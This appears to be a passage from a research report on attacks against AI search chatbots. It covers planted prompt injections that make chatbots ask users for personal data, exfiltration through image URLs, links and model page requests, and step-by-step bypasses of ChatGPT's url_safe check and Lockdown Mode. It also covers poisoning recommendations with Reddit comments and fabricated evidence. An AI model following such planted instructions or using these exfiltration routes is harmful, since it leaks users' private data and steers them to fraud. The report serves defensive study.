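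The requests that VortexPIA did produce look very different from a friendly conversation. In one example, Kimi-K2 answered a geometry problem and then asked five numbered questions about the user's full name, gender, phone number, medical history and favourite exercise. This is closer to the web form, which three quarters of people ignored, than to the reciprocal chatbot. A better-chosen topic would help the attacker, because a request for a name and phone number would seem less odd to someone who has asked how to contact their bank than to someone who has asked about geometry.

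People are also likely to meet more legitimate chatbots that ask questions. *Towards Proactive Information Probing* (2026) describes customer-service chatbots designed to gather useful information from customers while helping them. The researchers tested their chatbot with only six people, too few to show much about how many would answer. If such designs spread, a personal question will be a poor warning sign on its own.

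The VortexPIA tests also begin with the planted text already in the model's input. On the open web, an attacker would first have to get the chatbot to retrieve that text. Chang, Bao and colleagues say in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* that ordinary questions rarely retrieve a malicious text unless the attacker has optimised it for retrieval.

No published experiment appears to have had real people use a search chatbot that a planted page had caused to ask for their details. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Are You Sure?*. They gave 303 people everyday and professional tasks to complete with an AI assistant, and attacked the assistant during each task. In a web search task, a fake citation contained hidden instructions that disabled the assistant's search tool. The attacks worked on GPT-4o in 98.9% of the researchers' own checks, so nearly every participant should have encountered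 a working attack.

With only a general warning at the start, 8.6% noticed something unusual or answered "unsure", and 2.7% could say what had happened. Li and colleagues present these figures as shares of participants, but they are probably shares of tasks, since 85 of the 303 participants are listed in another table as having noticed an attack. The paper also gives two different sets of sizes for its comparison groups. Despite these inconsistencies, most people clearly missed most attacks.

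This matters for data collection because a user who notices nothing wrong has no reason to withhold an answer. But the 8.6% can't be used to estimate how many people would see through a request for personal details, because the search task didn't include one. A disabled tool is also easier to overlook than a question about a bank card, which the user has to read before answering.

### The participants and the age of the models

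All of these experiments used volunteers who differ from the general public. Zhan and colleagues required at least 500 completed tasks on Prolific, a 98% approval rating and previous experience with chatbots. Such people are paid to answer questions about their age, job and country, and may do so almost by habit. They also knew they were taking part in university research, so they could have trusted the chatbot more than one run by a stranger. Both effects would raise disclosure. On the other hand, Cao and colleagues note that Prolific attracts technically skilled users, and many participants in the trial protected themselves by giving false details.

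Experience with chatbots does not seem to make people more guarded. In a survey about health questions, *LLMs for health* (2026) found that people were more willing to disclose personal details to chatbots if they knew more about AI or used chatbots more often for health information. People who had never used a chatbot were less willing. By this measure, the trial's participants may have been more open than average. Most of the studies included few older people: the average age was 37 in the trial and 24 in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, and 70% of Li and colleagues' participants were under 35.

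Whether a model follows instructions planted in a web page depends on its training, and developers have worked on this since the six models in the VortexPIA tests came out, so those scores are weak evidence about the search chatbots of late 2026. People's reactions to a chatbot's questions probably change more slowly. The newer chatbots are also better at conversation, and in the trial the largest model obtained the most information without seeming any riskier. Participants did complain that it asked too many questions at once, but a more capable model could easily avoid that.

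## How does the information reach the attacker?

When a user types a phone number into a chat, the number goes to the company that runs the chatbot. The attacker who wrote the planted page can't read the conversation. A manipulated chatbot could therefore collect a name, an address and a card number without the attacker receiving any of them. The attacker gets these details only if a computer sends them somewhere the attacker can read or the user hands them over directly.

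OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes such an attack as needing a source and a sink. The source is a way to influence the system, such as a web page, and the sink is an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as following a link. Willison, in *41 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, argues that the route by which data leaves is generally the easiest part to remove. A search chatbot has to read strangers' pages, and users will keep giving it information and may already have given it a good deal. Schneier (2023), in *Data Exfiltration Using Indirect Prompt Injection*, quotes researchers who attacked Writer, a tool for drafting documents. A malicious website could make it send out the user's documents and chat history, or details that the model had persuaded the user to give.

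Most of the ways information leaves a chatbot depend on web addresses, which can hold text as well as a destination. When someone searches a shop's website, for example, their search words often appear at the end of the results page's address. The website receives the whole address and commonly keeps it in a log. If a chatbot puts a user's email address at the end of a link to the attacker's site and something then loads that link, the attacker can read the email address in the site's log. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that this can happen in the background, even when nothing sensitive appears in the chat.

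| Exit | What the user must do | What the user might notice | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image on an outside server | Nothing beyond using the chatbot | A small, odd or broken picture | Block outside images, or allow only approved servers |
| Link with data in its address | Click, unless an app previews the link | A long or strange address | Check the address, then show the user what it would send |
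| Page request by the model | Nothing beyond using the chatbot | Perhaps an unfamiliar site among the pages it opened | Stop the model from opening addresses it has composed |
| Fake page or phone line | Type or say the details | A wrong web address, or very little on the phone | None of the above |

### Images that load without a click

Chatbots format their answers in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, links and pictures. If an answer contains a picture, the user's browser fetches it automatically. Johann Rehberger, who writes the security blog Embrace The Red, used this feature against Bing Chat in 2023. He created a test page containing instructions that a stranger could leave in a comment or an advertisement. To show how much control an attacker would have over the chat, he had Bing Chat wait for two exchanges with the user before adding a picture to its reply. The picture's address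 contained an encoded summary of the page and the conversation, and a secret from elsewhere on the page. When the browser requested the picture, it sent this data to Rehberger's server.

Rehberger reported the flaw on 8 April 2023, and Microsoft told him on 15 June that it had been fixed. His later post on Embrace The Red, *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, dates the fix to May. As far as he could tell, Microsoft had added a content security policy, a list of servers the browser may load material from. The browser could now load pictures from only four Microsoft domains. Such a policy works even if nobody spots the injection, because the browser won't contact the attacker's server whatever the model writes.

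A mistake in the list can still let data out, though. Willison describes two lists that failed in 2025, both in workplace assistants rather than search chatbots. Salesforce's list still included a domain whose registration had expired, so researchers registered it and received customers' details there. Microsoft 365 Copilot allowed pictures to load from a Teams address that would forward the request to any other server. Both companies have since fixed these flaws.

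Another option is proxying, in which the chatbot company's server fetches each picture and passes it to the user. This hides the user's IP address (the number that identifies their internet connection) from the attacker. The attacker still receives any data in the picture's web address, so proxying alone would not have stopped the Bing leak.

### How researchers got past ChatGPT's link check

Rehberger told OpenAI about the same problem in early 2023, but says there was little interest in fixing it. OpenAI added a check called "url_safe" that December, though for a time its Mac and iPhone apps lacked it. Tenable's *HackedGPT*, published in November 2025, describes how the check worked on ChatGPT. The check classified links based on whether the domain was trustworthy, what extra text the address contained and what had happened in the conversation, and removed those classified as unsafe.

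The check always approved bing.com. Bing gives each page in its index a bing.com address that forwards visitors to the page itself, so a link to any indexed page could pass. Bing fixes these addresses in advance, so Tenable could not add a user's data to them. Instead, Tenable had Bing index one page for each letter of the alphabet and made ChatGPT load those pages in the order that spelled out the information.

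As another layer of protection, ChatGPT left page reading to a separate model, which identified itself as SearchGPT and had no access to the conversation or the user's memories (details that ChatGPT saves from earlier chats). An injection that reached only SearchGPT therefore could not steal this information. Tenable got round this by making SearchGPT put further instructions in its summary, which ChatGPT then read as part of the conversation and followed. A display bug hid these instructions from the user.

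In one Tenable demonstration on GPT-5, the first instruction was in a comment under a blog post. After the user asked for a summary and sent another message, ChatGPT leaked private information by loading a series of pictures. In another demonstration, on GPT-4o, ChatGPT saved the instruction to its memory and leaked data with every reply, including replies in later conversations. Tenable did most of its work on GPT-4o and confirmed that several of the attacks still worked on GPT-5. Its test with the LLM Ninjas site altered an answer but did not steal data. OpenAI worked with Tenable to fix some of the flaws.

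### Links and previews

When the chatbot puts the information in a link, as in the first Bing Chat demonstrations, the user normally has to click the link before the information reaches the attacker. A careful user could check the address first, but encoding can turn a name into characters the user wouldn't recognize.

Some messaging apps make the click unnecessary. Telegram and Slack can preview any link in a message, which requires fetching the linked page. PromptArmor, a security company, warns that if someone uses an AI agent through such an app, the preview can send their data to the attacker as soon as the agent's reply appears. On the chatbot's own website, the same reply would not send the data until the user clicked the link.

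### Requests that the model makes itself

A chatbot that opens web pages can also leak data by including it in the address of a page it requests. Willison describes an October 2025 demonstration by Brave, a browser company, against Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. The user gave Comet a screenshot that contained text too faint for a person to see and asked who the author was. Comet followed the instructions in the hidden text. It opened the user's Perplexity account page, found their email address and requested an outside page with the email address added to the end of the link. Comet could do this because the user was logged in to Perplexity. A chatbot without access to accounts could leak only information from the conversation or its memory.

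A search query is a weaker way to send data to an attacker than a page request, because it goes to a search company and not to a server that the attacker runs. Even so, OpenAI applies its newer check to both the searches that ChatGPT's deep-research agent makes and the pages it visits.

Anthropic and OpenAI both try to stop a model from opening an address it has built from private data. Under the rule Anthropic published in September 2025, Claude could open only addresses that had already appeared in the conversation, such as in the user's message or in search results. When Willison tested this in the consumer app, Claude could not open an address it had built itself. But an attacker could still supply the addresses, as the planted pages did in the later attack on Claude. Anthropic has since closed this gap.

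In January 2026, OpenAI explained how ChatGPT decides which links to load automatically. The company uses a web crawler, a program that collects public pages and has no access to anyone's conversations. If the crawler has already recorded the exact address, ChatGPT may load it automatically, because an address that was public before the chat is unlikely to contain the user's secrets. If not, ChatGPT looks for another site or warns the user that the link is unverified and may include information from the conversation. OpenAI had decided against relying on a list of trusted sites, partly because many such sites forward visitors elsewhere, which is how the Bing links had worked. A strict list would also produce so many warnings that people would learn to click through them.

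By March 2026, OpenAI said that its check would either show the user the information and ask for confirmation, or block the request. It also said that in most of the attacks it knows of, the model refuses before the check is needed, but it gave no numbers. Asking the user works only if they read the warning and recognise their own data in it, which should be easier with a name than with an encoded summary.

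Embrace The Red calls the new check a significant improvement but warns that data can still leak. A large website or blog may already have 36 public pages, enough to assign one to each letter and digit. The model could then spell out a phone number by opening pages that the crawler has recorded, and no single address would contain anything private. OpenAI's technical paper acknowledges this method. Rehberger suggests stopping the model from opening the same address twice in a session, which would interfere with the method whenever a digit repeats. He had not tested whether OpenAI already did this.

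He also expects some developers at OpenAI to build features without the check because they don't know about it. Leaks through other parts of ChatGPT later in 2026 suggest that this kind of concern was justified, although not all of them involved a missing link check.

### Closing most of the exits at once

In March 2026, the security company Check Point reported that the isolated area where ChatGPT runs program code had a hidden connection to the internet. According to Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026), a single malicious prompt could use this connection to send out a user's messages and uploaded files without the user's knowledge.

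OpenAI introduced a stricter setting, Lockdown Mode, in June. When it is on, ChatGPT reads only stored copies of web pages, cannot retrieve pictures from the web and has no deep-research agent (OpenAI, *Lockdown Mode*). As a result, search results may be out of date or missing. The setting is optional, and OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* describes it as unnecessary for most users. It does not prevent prompt injection, because a stored page can still contain instructions that distort an answer. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, thought the setting looked "really good".

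Check Point then found a way past Lockdown Mode. A flaw in the feature that previews web code inside ChatGPT let content escape the restrictions, and in the desktop app, chat data could leave without the user clicking anything. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026). The attacker had to reach the user through a crafted prompt, a custom chatbot or a shared chat, rather than through search results. In October, Parameter Labs described another attack that began outside search, with a link to a shared chat. Private data left ChatGPT through the address of an image, much as it had left Bing Chat in 2023, according to Willison's *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts* (2026). OpenAI has fixed that flaw too.

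### False alerts inside ChatGPT

An attacker needs none of this if the chatbot will display a convincing message that sends the user to a fake page. The security company Permiso showed how in its report *ChatGPhish*, published on 29 May 2026. Its researchers added instructions to a project page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and to an ordinary web page of their own. They opened each page in Firefox and used a menu option that has ChatGPT summarise it.

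ChatGPT wrote a real summary and then continued with the attacker's text. On the GitHub page, that text was a notice that someone had added a new device to the user's account, with a link. The link worked, and nothing showed that it came from the page rather than from ChatGPT. Another version replaced the link with a QR code to move the user from the computer to a phone. Permiso argues that this avoids the computer's defences, including the browser's list of dangerous sites and the password manager, which compares a page's address with the one it has saved. A password manager on the phone could still make that comparison.

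The QR code was an image on an outside server, and ChatGPT loaded it automatically. The server's owner could then see the user's IP address, browser type and the exact time of the answer. This could confirm that a particular person had read the page through ChatGPT, but it did not reveal what they had said in the chat. Any passwords or card numbers would have to come from the page the user opened next. Permiso does not give a success rate or name the model. The user also had to open the attacker's page and ask for a summary, so the test provides little evidence about pages that a chatbot finds by searching.

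Permiso first reported the problem to OpenAI on 29 April. OpenAI replied the next day that it could not reproduce it from the details given. Permiso sent a fuller report on 1 May, which OpenAI first classed as "Not Applicable" and later as a duplicate of an issue someone else had already reported. CloudEagle's *ChatGPhish* (2026), a software vendor's article, says that The Register reproduced the behaviour on the day Permiso published. Two days later, eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* (2026) found no sign of a fix, but it relied on Permiso's timeline and did not test this itself.

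OpenAI had said in January that ChatGPT would not automatically load an address its crawler had never seen, so it is unclear why the pictures loaded. Firefox may be part of the reason, because it passes the page's text into the chat. As Rehberger understands it, ChatGPT treats any address in a user's message as safe. If the page's text arrived as part of that message, ChatGPT would have treated the attacker's addresses as safe too. Neither OpenAI nor Mozilla has confirmed this. Willison had noticed in 2025 that Anthropic's rule had the same weakness, since many applications paste outside text into what the model receives as the user's message.

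### When the user types the details in

Suppose a search chatbot sends a bank customer to a copy of the bank's login page. The link contains nothing about the customer, so checking the address for private data would not catch it. If the chatbot found the page by searching, the page is already public, and OpenAI's crawler may well have recorded it. A very new page might trigger the warning about unverified links. That warning advises people to make sure they trust the link, but it is mainly about information from the conversation, and this customer has not yet given any.

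The customer then types a password into the page, and the browser sends it to the attacker as it would with any form, without involving the chatbot. Blocking outside pictures does not prevent this, and neither does Lockdown Mode, which limits what ChatGPT sends but not what a person enters on another website. OpenAI acknowledges that its link check does not guarantee that a page is trustworthy or that a site won't try to manipulate the user.

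Older link checks could sometimes help, because they also checked the site's reputation. The version Tenable studied removed links to untrusted domains, which might have caught an unfamiliar phishing site. But in demonstrations on both GPT-4o and GPT-5, Tenable got a phishing link past it by using a bing.com address. The attack required only a comment under a blog post that the user had asked ChatGPT to summarise.

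When a chatbot gives a false support number, the customer calls it and reads out their card details. There is no web address for the customer, browser or password manager to check. To prevent this, the chatbot would have to detect that the number was false before including it in an answer, or the customer would have to compare it with the one on the back of their card.

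## How can a manipulated page win a recommendation without hidden instructions?

The BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain published an article on his own website about the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs. It described a South Dakota contest that never took place and ranked Germain first, ahead of invented reporters and real ones who had given their permission. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google were both repeating this when asked, he said in an interview for Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. The security company Netcraft dates the test to February 2026 in *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* (2026). The test used the simplest form of fabricated evidence, a single false page on a site with little traffic, and the page contained no instructions for the models.

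Germain also invented some traffic police officers who were famous for Hula-Hooping. When his interviewer searched Google for them during the recording, the AI Overview described their feats. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published an article naming herself the winner of a later contest in Paris, but the chatbot still named Germain as champion. Germain thinks this was mainly because several pages now repeated his claim, including his own BBC article about the hoax, which said the claim was untrue. If he is right, even a correction can make a chatbot more likely to repeat a false claim.

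Both hoaxes were about subjects that almost nobody else had written about, so the search engine had no better page to return and the model read nothing that contradicted the false one. Someone promoting a fake shop or a dishonest broker has a harder task, because their page must first appear in the results alongside well-known companies, and the model must then recommend it.

### Persuading a model that has already found the page

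In early tests of manipulated recommendations, researchers assumed that the chatbot would retrieve the manipulated page. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, created 50 web pages for invented cameras, books and news. The pages ranked too low to appear in an ordinary search, so the researchers mostly asked Bing Copilot and Perplexity for recommendations from their own site. They used the name "preference manipulation attack" for text that makes a model favour one product over its competitors.

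Before the attack, Bing always recommended both of two similar cameras. When the page for one of them used the attack, Bing recommended that camera 2.5 times as often as the other, because it now frequently left the other out. The researchers also compared an invented camera with real ones from makers such as Nikon and Fujifilm. The attack raised the invented camera's recommendation rate from 34.0% to 59.4%, slightly above the 57.9% for the real cameras. These results date from March 2024 at the latest, when the researchers reported them to the companies.

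Most of the pages contained hidden instructions, so the figures don't measure the effect of false claims alone. But Nestaas and colleagues found that a page sometimes succeeded just by greeting Bing and praising the product. They also tested plugins, outside services that GPT-4 and Claude 3 could choose between. Mild praise in a plugin's description had little effect, but wildly exaggerated claims about the plugin or its rivals worked without any instruction.

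The researchers also found that when four products competed, each seller gained by attacking, whatever the others did. But as more sellers attacked, all of them received fewer recommendations than if none had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Claude 3 Opus, which the researchers used through Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything when it read several attacks at once.

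Ordinary rewriting has much weaker effects. In *C-SEO Bench*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) tested changes that an honest website owner might make, such as adding quotations, simplifying the language or sounding more authoritative. They used more than 1,900 queries about products, news and other subjects, and checked whether a chatbot cited the rewritten document earlier than the original. With GPT-4o-mini (July 2024 version), they found a statistically significant improvement in only three of 54 combinations of method and subject, all involving retail products or video games. They found none with Claude 3.5 Haiku.

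The most successful rewriting method put a short summary at the top of the document. For retail products, it moved the document up by an average of 0.36 places in GPT-4o-mini's citations, although 61.0% of documents stayed where they were and 12.8% fell. Placing a document first in the model's input, without rewriting it, moved it up by 2.77 places. A chatbot's search system normally decides that order, so a seller may gain more from improving the page's search ranking than from rewriting the page. The benefit of rewriting also shrank towards zero as more competing documents used the same method, since one can move up only if another moves down.

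Puerto and colleagues deliberately left out malicious methods, so the weak results for honest rewriting don't show how well a fraudster would do by inventing an award, a test result or a very low price. An earlier paper on GEO by Aggarwal and colleagues reported better results, but it mainly counted how many words of the answer were about a page, and a chatbot can write more about a product and still list it last. According to *GEO-Bench* (2026), a comparison of methods for manipulating rankings, changing the evaluation script alone can change a method's measured gain five-fold.

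### Getting into the search results

Fraudsters have decades of experience with search spam. To test whether it still works, Chen, Hong and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai collected 1,000 spam sites that had reached the top 50 Google results for a particular query (*Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation*, 2026). Some hid an illicit advertisement in copied news text or showed Google a different page from the one visitors saw. Others used popular keywords, networks of sites linking to one another, or redirects from reputable websites.

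The researchers then gave the same queries to nine search chatbots, three times each. ChatGPT and the five open-source systems used GPT-4o-mini, Gemini used version 1.5, and the other two were Perplexity's Sonar and a smaller service called Komo. Together they kept out 99.78% of the spam. In 15.7% of cases, the chatbot did not search at all. When it did search, the spam site was missing from the results 98.2% of the time. When the site did turn up, the chatbot left it out of the final references 85.2% of the time. The share that got through was therefore:

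0.843 × 0.018 × 0.148 ≈ 0.0022, or 0.22%

Query rewriting seems to explain much of the loss at the search step. When the researchers entered the chatbots' rewritten queries into Google, 98.16% of those queries no longer returned the original spam site. A page tuned to one exact phrase can disappear from the results when the chatbot searches for a slightly different phrase.

The team tested only spam that had already got past Google, so Google would score zero on the same test, and the result does not mean that chatbots are 99.78% safer. Google had also returned up to 590,000 results for the team's 11,800 keywords, and the team's classifiers found only 1,602 usable examples of spam among them. ChatGPT let no spam through, partly because it ran no search for 75.8% of the queries. It often treated a string of keywords as a statement, so a person asking a full question might trigger a search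 more often. The stage-by-stage figures imply that about 0.6% of the spam got through on Perplexity and 1.6% on Komo.

In a second experiment, Chen, Hong and colleagues built 450 websites promoting different brands of the same type of product. Fifty were plain pages, 50 used an old spam technique, and the rest each used one of seven techniques designed for search chatbots. The two most effective techniques were splitting the text into shorter paragraphs and filling the page with queries that a chatbot was likely to generate. Of the test pages that Perplexity retrieved, 28.1% had short paragraphs, 19.8% contained the predicted queries and 7.3% were plain.

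The researchers say the two techniques double the "manipulation rate", but the comparison is with plain pages, not with the spam from their first experiment. The percentages are shares of the test pages that a chatbot selected, not the chance that a page would deceive it. Results varied between systems. On the open-source Perplexica, pages with predicted queries did worse than plain ones, at 7.6% against 20.3%. Some samples were tiny. Perplexity's figures for pages in the final references are all multiples of 12.5%, which suggests as few as eight references in total.

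Netcraft also concludes that the retrieval stage catches generic spam but not content designed for AI search. The experiment can't establish this, because the researchers told the chatbots to search only the test websites, so those pages never had to compete with the rest of the web. The models behind ChatGPT and Gemini refused to open the test sites.

*SAGEO Arena* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested ten ways of rewriting the main text of a page, with the rewritten pages competing in a collection of 171,003 web documents. The system used a keyword search, a second model to reorder the results and GPT-5-mini to write the answer. On average, rewriting lowered the share of pages that reached the top 20 search results from 58% to 53%, and the share that GPT-5-mini cited from 50% to 47%. Some rewrites replaced ordinary words with ones that few users would type, such as "alimentary routines"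 for "eating". The loss at the retrieval stage was much smaller when the search compared meanings instead of keywords.

Rewriting only the title, description, headings and machine-readable labels worked better, raising the share in the top 20 to 71%, although citations rose only to 52%. A combined method that treated each stage differently reached 75% for the top 20 and 58% for citations. The rewriting model was not given the user's question, so an attacker who can guess it might do better.

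In another comparison, Llama 3.3 and GPT-5-mini rewrote the same pages. Llama's versions tended to be short and full of keywords, and they ranked best in the initial search more often than GPT-5-mini's (42.2% of cases against 38.0%). At the answer stage, however, GPT-5-mini's versions won 73.2% of the time and Llama's only 7.0%. Keywords helped a page get found, but the model writing the answer more often chose pages that addressed the question.

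### Adding a comment to a page that already ranks

An attacker can avoid much of this competition by writing on a page that chatbots already retrieve. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) tested this at Cornell Tech on three open-source deep-research agents (STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink), using Google search results and GPT-4o-mini. A date in one of the published reports suggests that they ran the main tests around March 2026.

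The researchers used 176 questions on 11 topics, such as cancelling Amazon Prime, antivirus software, cryptocurrency and Mexican food near Austin. Most of the questions on a topic were different wordings of the same request. The researchers chose topics where public advice is useful and manipulation could be profitable, so the topics were not a random sample of what people search for.

Between 17% and 23% of the pages the agents retrieved came from sites with user-generated content, and more than half of those were on Reddit. Each agent retrieved at least one such page for two or more questions in at least 10 of the 11 topics. The researchers measure this with a recurrence score:

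ρ<sub>A</sub>(u; Q) = (1/|Q|) Σ<sub>q∈Q</sub> 1[u ∈ R<sub>A</sub>(q)]

Here u is a page, Q is the set of questions on a topic, |Q| is the number of questions, and R<sub>A</sub>(q) is the set of pages that agent A retrieves for question q. The last term is 1 if the page is in that set and 0 if it isn't. The score is the share of questions for which the agent retrieves the page. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 wordings of a question comparing two vacuum cleaners, so the video's score is 11/11, or 1.

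A comment planted on Reddit probably benefits from the site's standing. Chen, Hong and colleagues found that most search chatbots favoured high-ranking domains, and warned that attackers could exploit this by posting comments on reputable sites. Reddit also licenses its content to Google for $60 million a year and to OpenAI for an estimated $70 million. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, these deals make Reddit appear more often when people search for content online.

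For each agent and topic, the Cornell team chose the public page that came up most often. Their software intercepted the search results and, whenever the page appeared, added about 13 words to its snippet, so the team didn't have to post anything on the page itself. The added text recommended an invented business and closely matched the subject of the questions. In the Austin topic, it praised a restaurant called Sol Azteca, and Co-STORM then described the restaurant as "highly recommended" and cited the Reddit thread.

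If the page did not come up, the agent never saw the added words. This let the Cornell researchers measure retrieval and persuasion separately:

Pr[M] = Pr[E] × Pr[M | E]

E stands for exposure, meaning that the altered result reached the agent. M means that the finished report mentioned the invented business. Pr[M | E] is the chance of a mention when exposure has occurred. The equation holds because no report mentioned the business without exposure. These are the results when the researchers altered one page per topic, with a final column for three pages:

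| Agent | Exposure | Mention given exposure | Mention in all reports | Mention in all reports, three pages altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% | 40.9% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% | 45.8% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% | 32.8% |

The table shows that the study's best-known figure, 38–51%, is the share of generated reports that mentioned the business when the search engine had returned the altered snippet. The researchers describe it this way in the introduction, and Tom's Guide's *A 13-word Reddit comment can trick AI search into recommending scams* does too. In the abstract, the researchers incorrectly describe it as the share of reports that cited the planted text. Across all reports, the agents mentioned the business 22–37% of the time.

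A later test on medical supplements provides the counts needed to work through the equation for one subject. Companies selling peptides and hormone treatments had been posting in the Reddit forum r/biohackers to influence chatbots, according to its moderators in 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*. The Cornell team adapted 460 questions from Reddit posts about such substances, and tried to make Co-STORM recommend a compound that did not exist. The planted text reached the agent in 99 runs, and 46 reports mentioned the compound:

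Pr[E] = 99/460 = 21.5%

Pr[M | E] = 46/99 = 46.5%

Pr[M] = 0.215 × 0.465 = 10.0%

The attacker's main difficulty with Co-STORM was getting the planted text retrieved. The agent retrieved it only about a third as often as in the main test, probably because the questions were more varied. When it did, it was almost as likely to mention the compound as it had been to mention the business in the main test, where it did so in 50.6% of exposed runs. If the exposure rate had matched the main test's 60.6%, the compound would have appeared in about 28% of reports.

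The success rate also depended on what the planted text promoted. When it promoted a roadside assistance company, STORM mentioned the company every time it saw the text, and Co-STORM did so 67% of the time. For an invented cryptocurrency, the rates were 0% for STORM and 30% for Co-STORM. The researchers suggest that the model is more sceptical of an unknown cryptocurrency. Some topics had only 11 questions, so a few reports could change these percentages considerably.

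In 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, Harold Triedman, one of the researchers, said that a short text is particularly convincing to a model when it closely resembles the question. His colleague Tingwei Zhang said that models treat a random Reddit comment and a government website almost the same. The experiment fits Triedman's explanation, because the team could see most of each topic's questions when it wrote the planted text. It did not test Zhang's by pairing a comment with a government page that contradicted it.

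### How much the Cornell result says about real searches

Adding the words directly to the snippet gave the attacker an advantage. On the live web, a search engine chooses which part of a Reddit thread to show and may leave out a new comment. The researchers therefore also placed about 130 words at the end of complete threads. The planted text made up less than 4% of the text the agents retrieved, but the agents still mentioned the business in 30–53% of exposed runs. This test altered three pages per topic, so its exposure rates can't be compared directly with those for a single altered page.

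Neither version tested whether a comment would survive on Reddit. Moderators might delete it, and a search engine might index it late or never. GPT-4o-mini was also already an old model at the time of the tests, which don't show how newer models respond to false evidence.

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov counted commercial agents' citations rather than attacking the agents, because an attack would have meant publishing false information where real users could find it. They asked Gemini Deep Research and OpenAI Deep Research the same 176 questions. Of Gemini's 5,157 citations, 623 (12.1%) were to user-generated content, including one YouTube video about cancelling an internet contract that it cited for 19 questions. Of the OpenAI agent's 748 citations, three (0.4%) were to user-generated content.

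Gemini uses pages that strangers can add to, but the count doesn't show whether it would repeat a planted recommendation. OpenAI's low figure doesn't prove that its agent is safe either, because the agent may read Reddit threads without citing them, and outsiders can't see which pages it retrieves.

The invented businesses were harmless, but one shows how the method could be used for fraud. For questions about cancelling an Xfinity internet contract, the planted text promoted a service called CancelEase. STORM's report then included the claim that some customers had turned to such services for help. A criminal could set up a real website under a name like that and ask visitors for their account password or card number.

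### Where does marketing become manipulation?

Researchers disagree about which of these techniques count as attacks. Chen, Hong and colleagues include shorter paragraphs, extra images, more subheadings and a question-and-answer format. Kim and colleagues recommend similar editing as legitimate optimisation. They advise putting the main claim first, making each statement clear by itself and placing key names and numbers in the headings, as a good editor might. The Fudan team considers the changes an attack because it assumes that the person making them wants to promote an untrustworthy site. Google's rule against separate pages for every likely query also depends on purpose, which an outsider has to guess.

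Puerto and colleagues offer a test that is easier to apply. They regard their methods as ethical because the methods change only documents that the content creator owns. This test would rule out planting a comment in someone else's forum, but it would allow Germain's hot-dog article, since he owned the website. It would also allow criminals to fill their own fake shop with invented reviews.

Some common marketing falls between these cases. Germain cites an unnamed study in which, in about 44% of cases, ChatGPT used a blog post where a company ranked itself first. A reader on the company's website can see who wrote the ranking and allow for bias, but a chatbot can repeat it as if it were independent advice, showing the source only in a link that few people open. The post may contain nothing false, but users who don't open the link miss the main reason to doubt the ranking, which is that the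 company wrote it.

Readers of a public forum may not know who wrote a post. The moderator of r/biohackers described to 404 Media a thread that appeared to come from an ordinary person worried about their cholesterol. It included screenshots from a health app, and after other users had replied, the poster added a link to the app. The moderator deleted the thread and believes the app's creators wrote it. If so, they misled readers about who was posting, even if everything they said about the app was true.

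Moderators can't easily catch this from the text alone. As Zhang points out, they can hardly forbid people to recommend a restaurant. Reddit told 404 Media that it has long experience of detecting fake accounts and coordinated posting, and that it asks suspicious automated accounts to verify that a human runs them. Checking behaviour in this way may reveal a campaign that no single comment would. Software that analyses the text has the same difficulty as moderators. In *GEO-Bench*, a language model could detect every effective method of manipulation to some extent, but many promotional edits still passed when the researchers fixed the rate of false alarms.

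Rules about style would do little to prevent fraud. A fake shop can have the same short paragraphs, accurate headings and helpful list of questions and answers as an honest one. Penalising that format would hurt legitimate businesses, and the criminal could switch to another. The shop is fraudulent because it takes payment and sends nothing, which a model can't discover by reading the page.

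## Which works better on recent models, hidden instructions or fabricated evidence?

Fabricated evidence worked far better than hidden instructions in a June 2026 study by Chen and colleagues, which tested both methods on the same 44 questions and the same 13 models. When an invented institution praised a product and two other planted pages cited it, the models recommended the product in 37.2% of cases, compared with 0.3% for instructions hidden in a page's code. Hidden instructions also worked on Bing Chat in 2023, and a 13-word recommendation worked on open-source deep-research agents in 2026, but those two results can't be compared because the models, questions and goals were all different.

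### How SearchGEO compared them

SearchGEO, a test by Chen and colleagues, has 11 questions each on health, finance, law and consumer technology, such as password managers. For each question, the researchers invented something for an attacker to promote and prepared a reference answer based on authoritative sources. For a question about supplements for type 2 diabetes, they invented a product called "GlucoBalance Pro".

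To compare the models fairly on the same search results, the researchers ran the questions and likely follow-up queries through Google in advance and saved the results. When a model searched, a program returned up to ten of these and, in the attack runs, replaced the first one or the first three with planted pages. If the model searched again, a query close to a saved one could return the planted pages again, but any other query went to a live search that never contained them.

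Each model answered every question seven times, once with untouched search results and once with each of six kinds of planted content. GPT-5.4-mini then judged whether each answer endorsed the attacker's product. It counted recommendations that came with advice to consult a doctor first, but not mentions that rejected the product. This rule is sensible for studying fraud because a cautious recommendation still sends the user to the product. None of the 572 answers based on untouched results endorsed an invented product, after the researchers corrected one mistake by the judge.

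GPT-5.4-mini judged the answers, but it also drafted the planted pages and was one of the 13 models tested, so it could have favoured itself. Claude Opus 4.7 checked a sample of GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts on its own answers and agreed with all of them. When Claude Opus 4.7 rewrote a sample of the planted pages, GPT-5.4-mini's results hardly changed.

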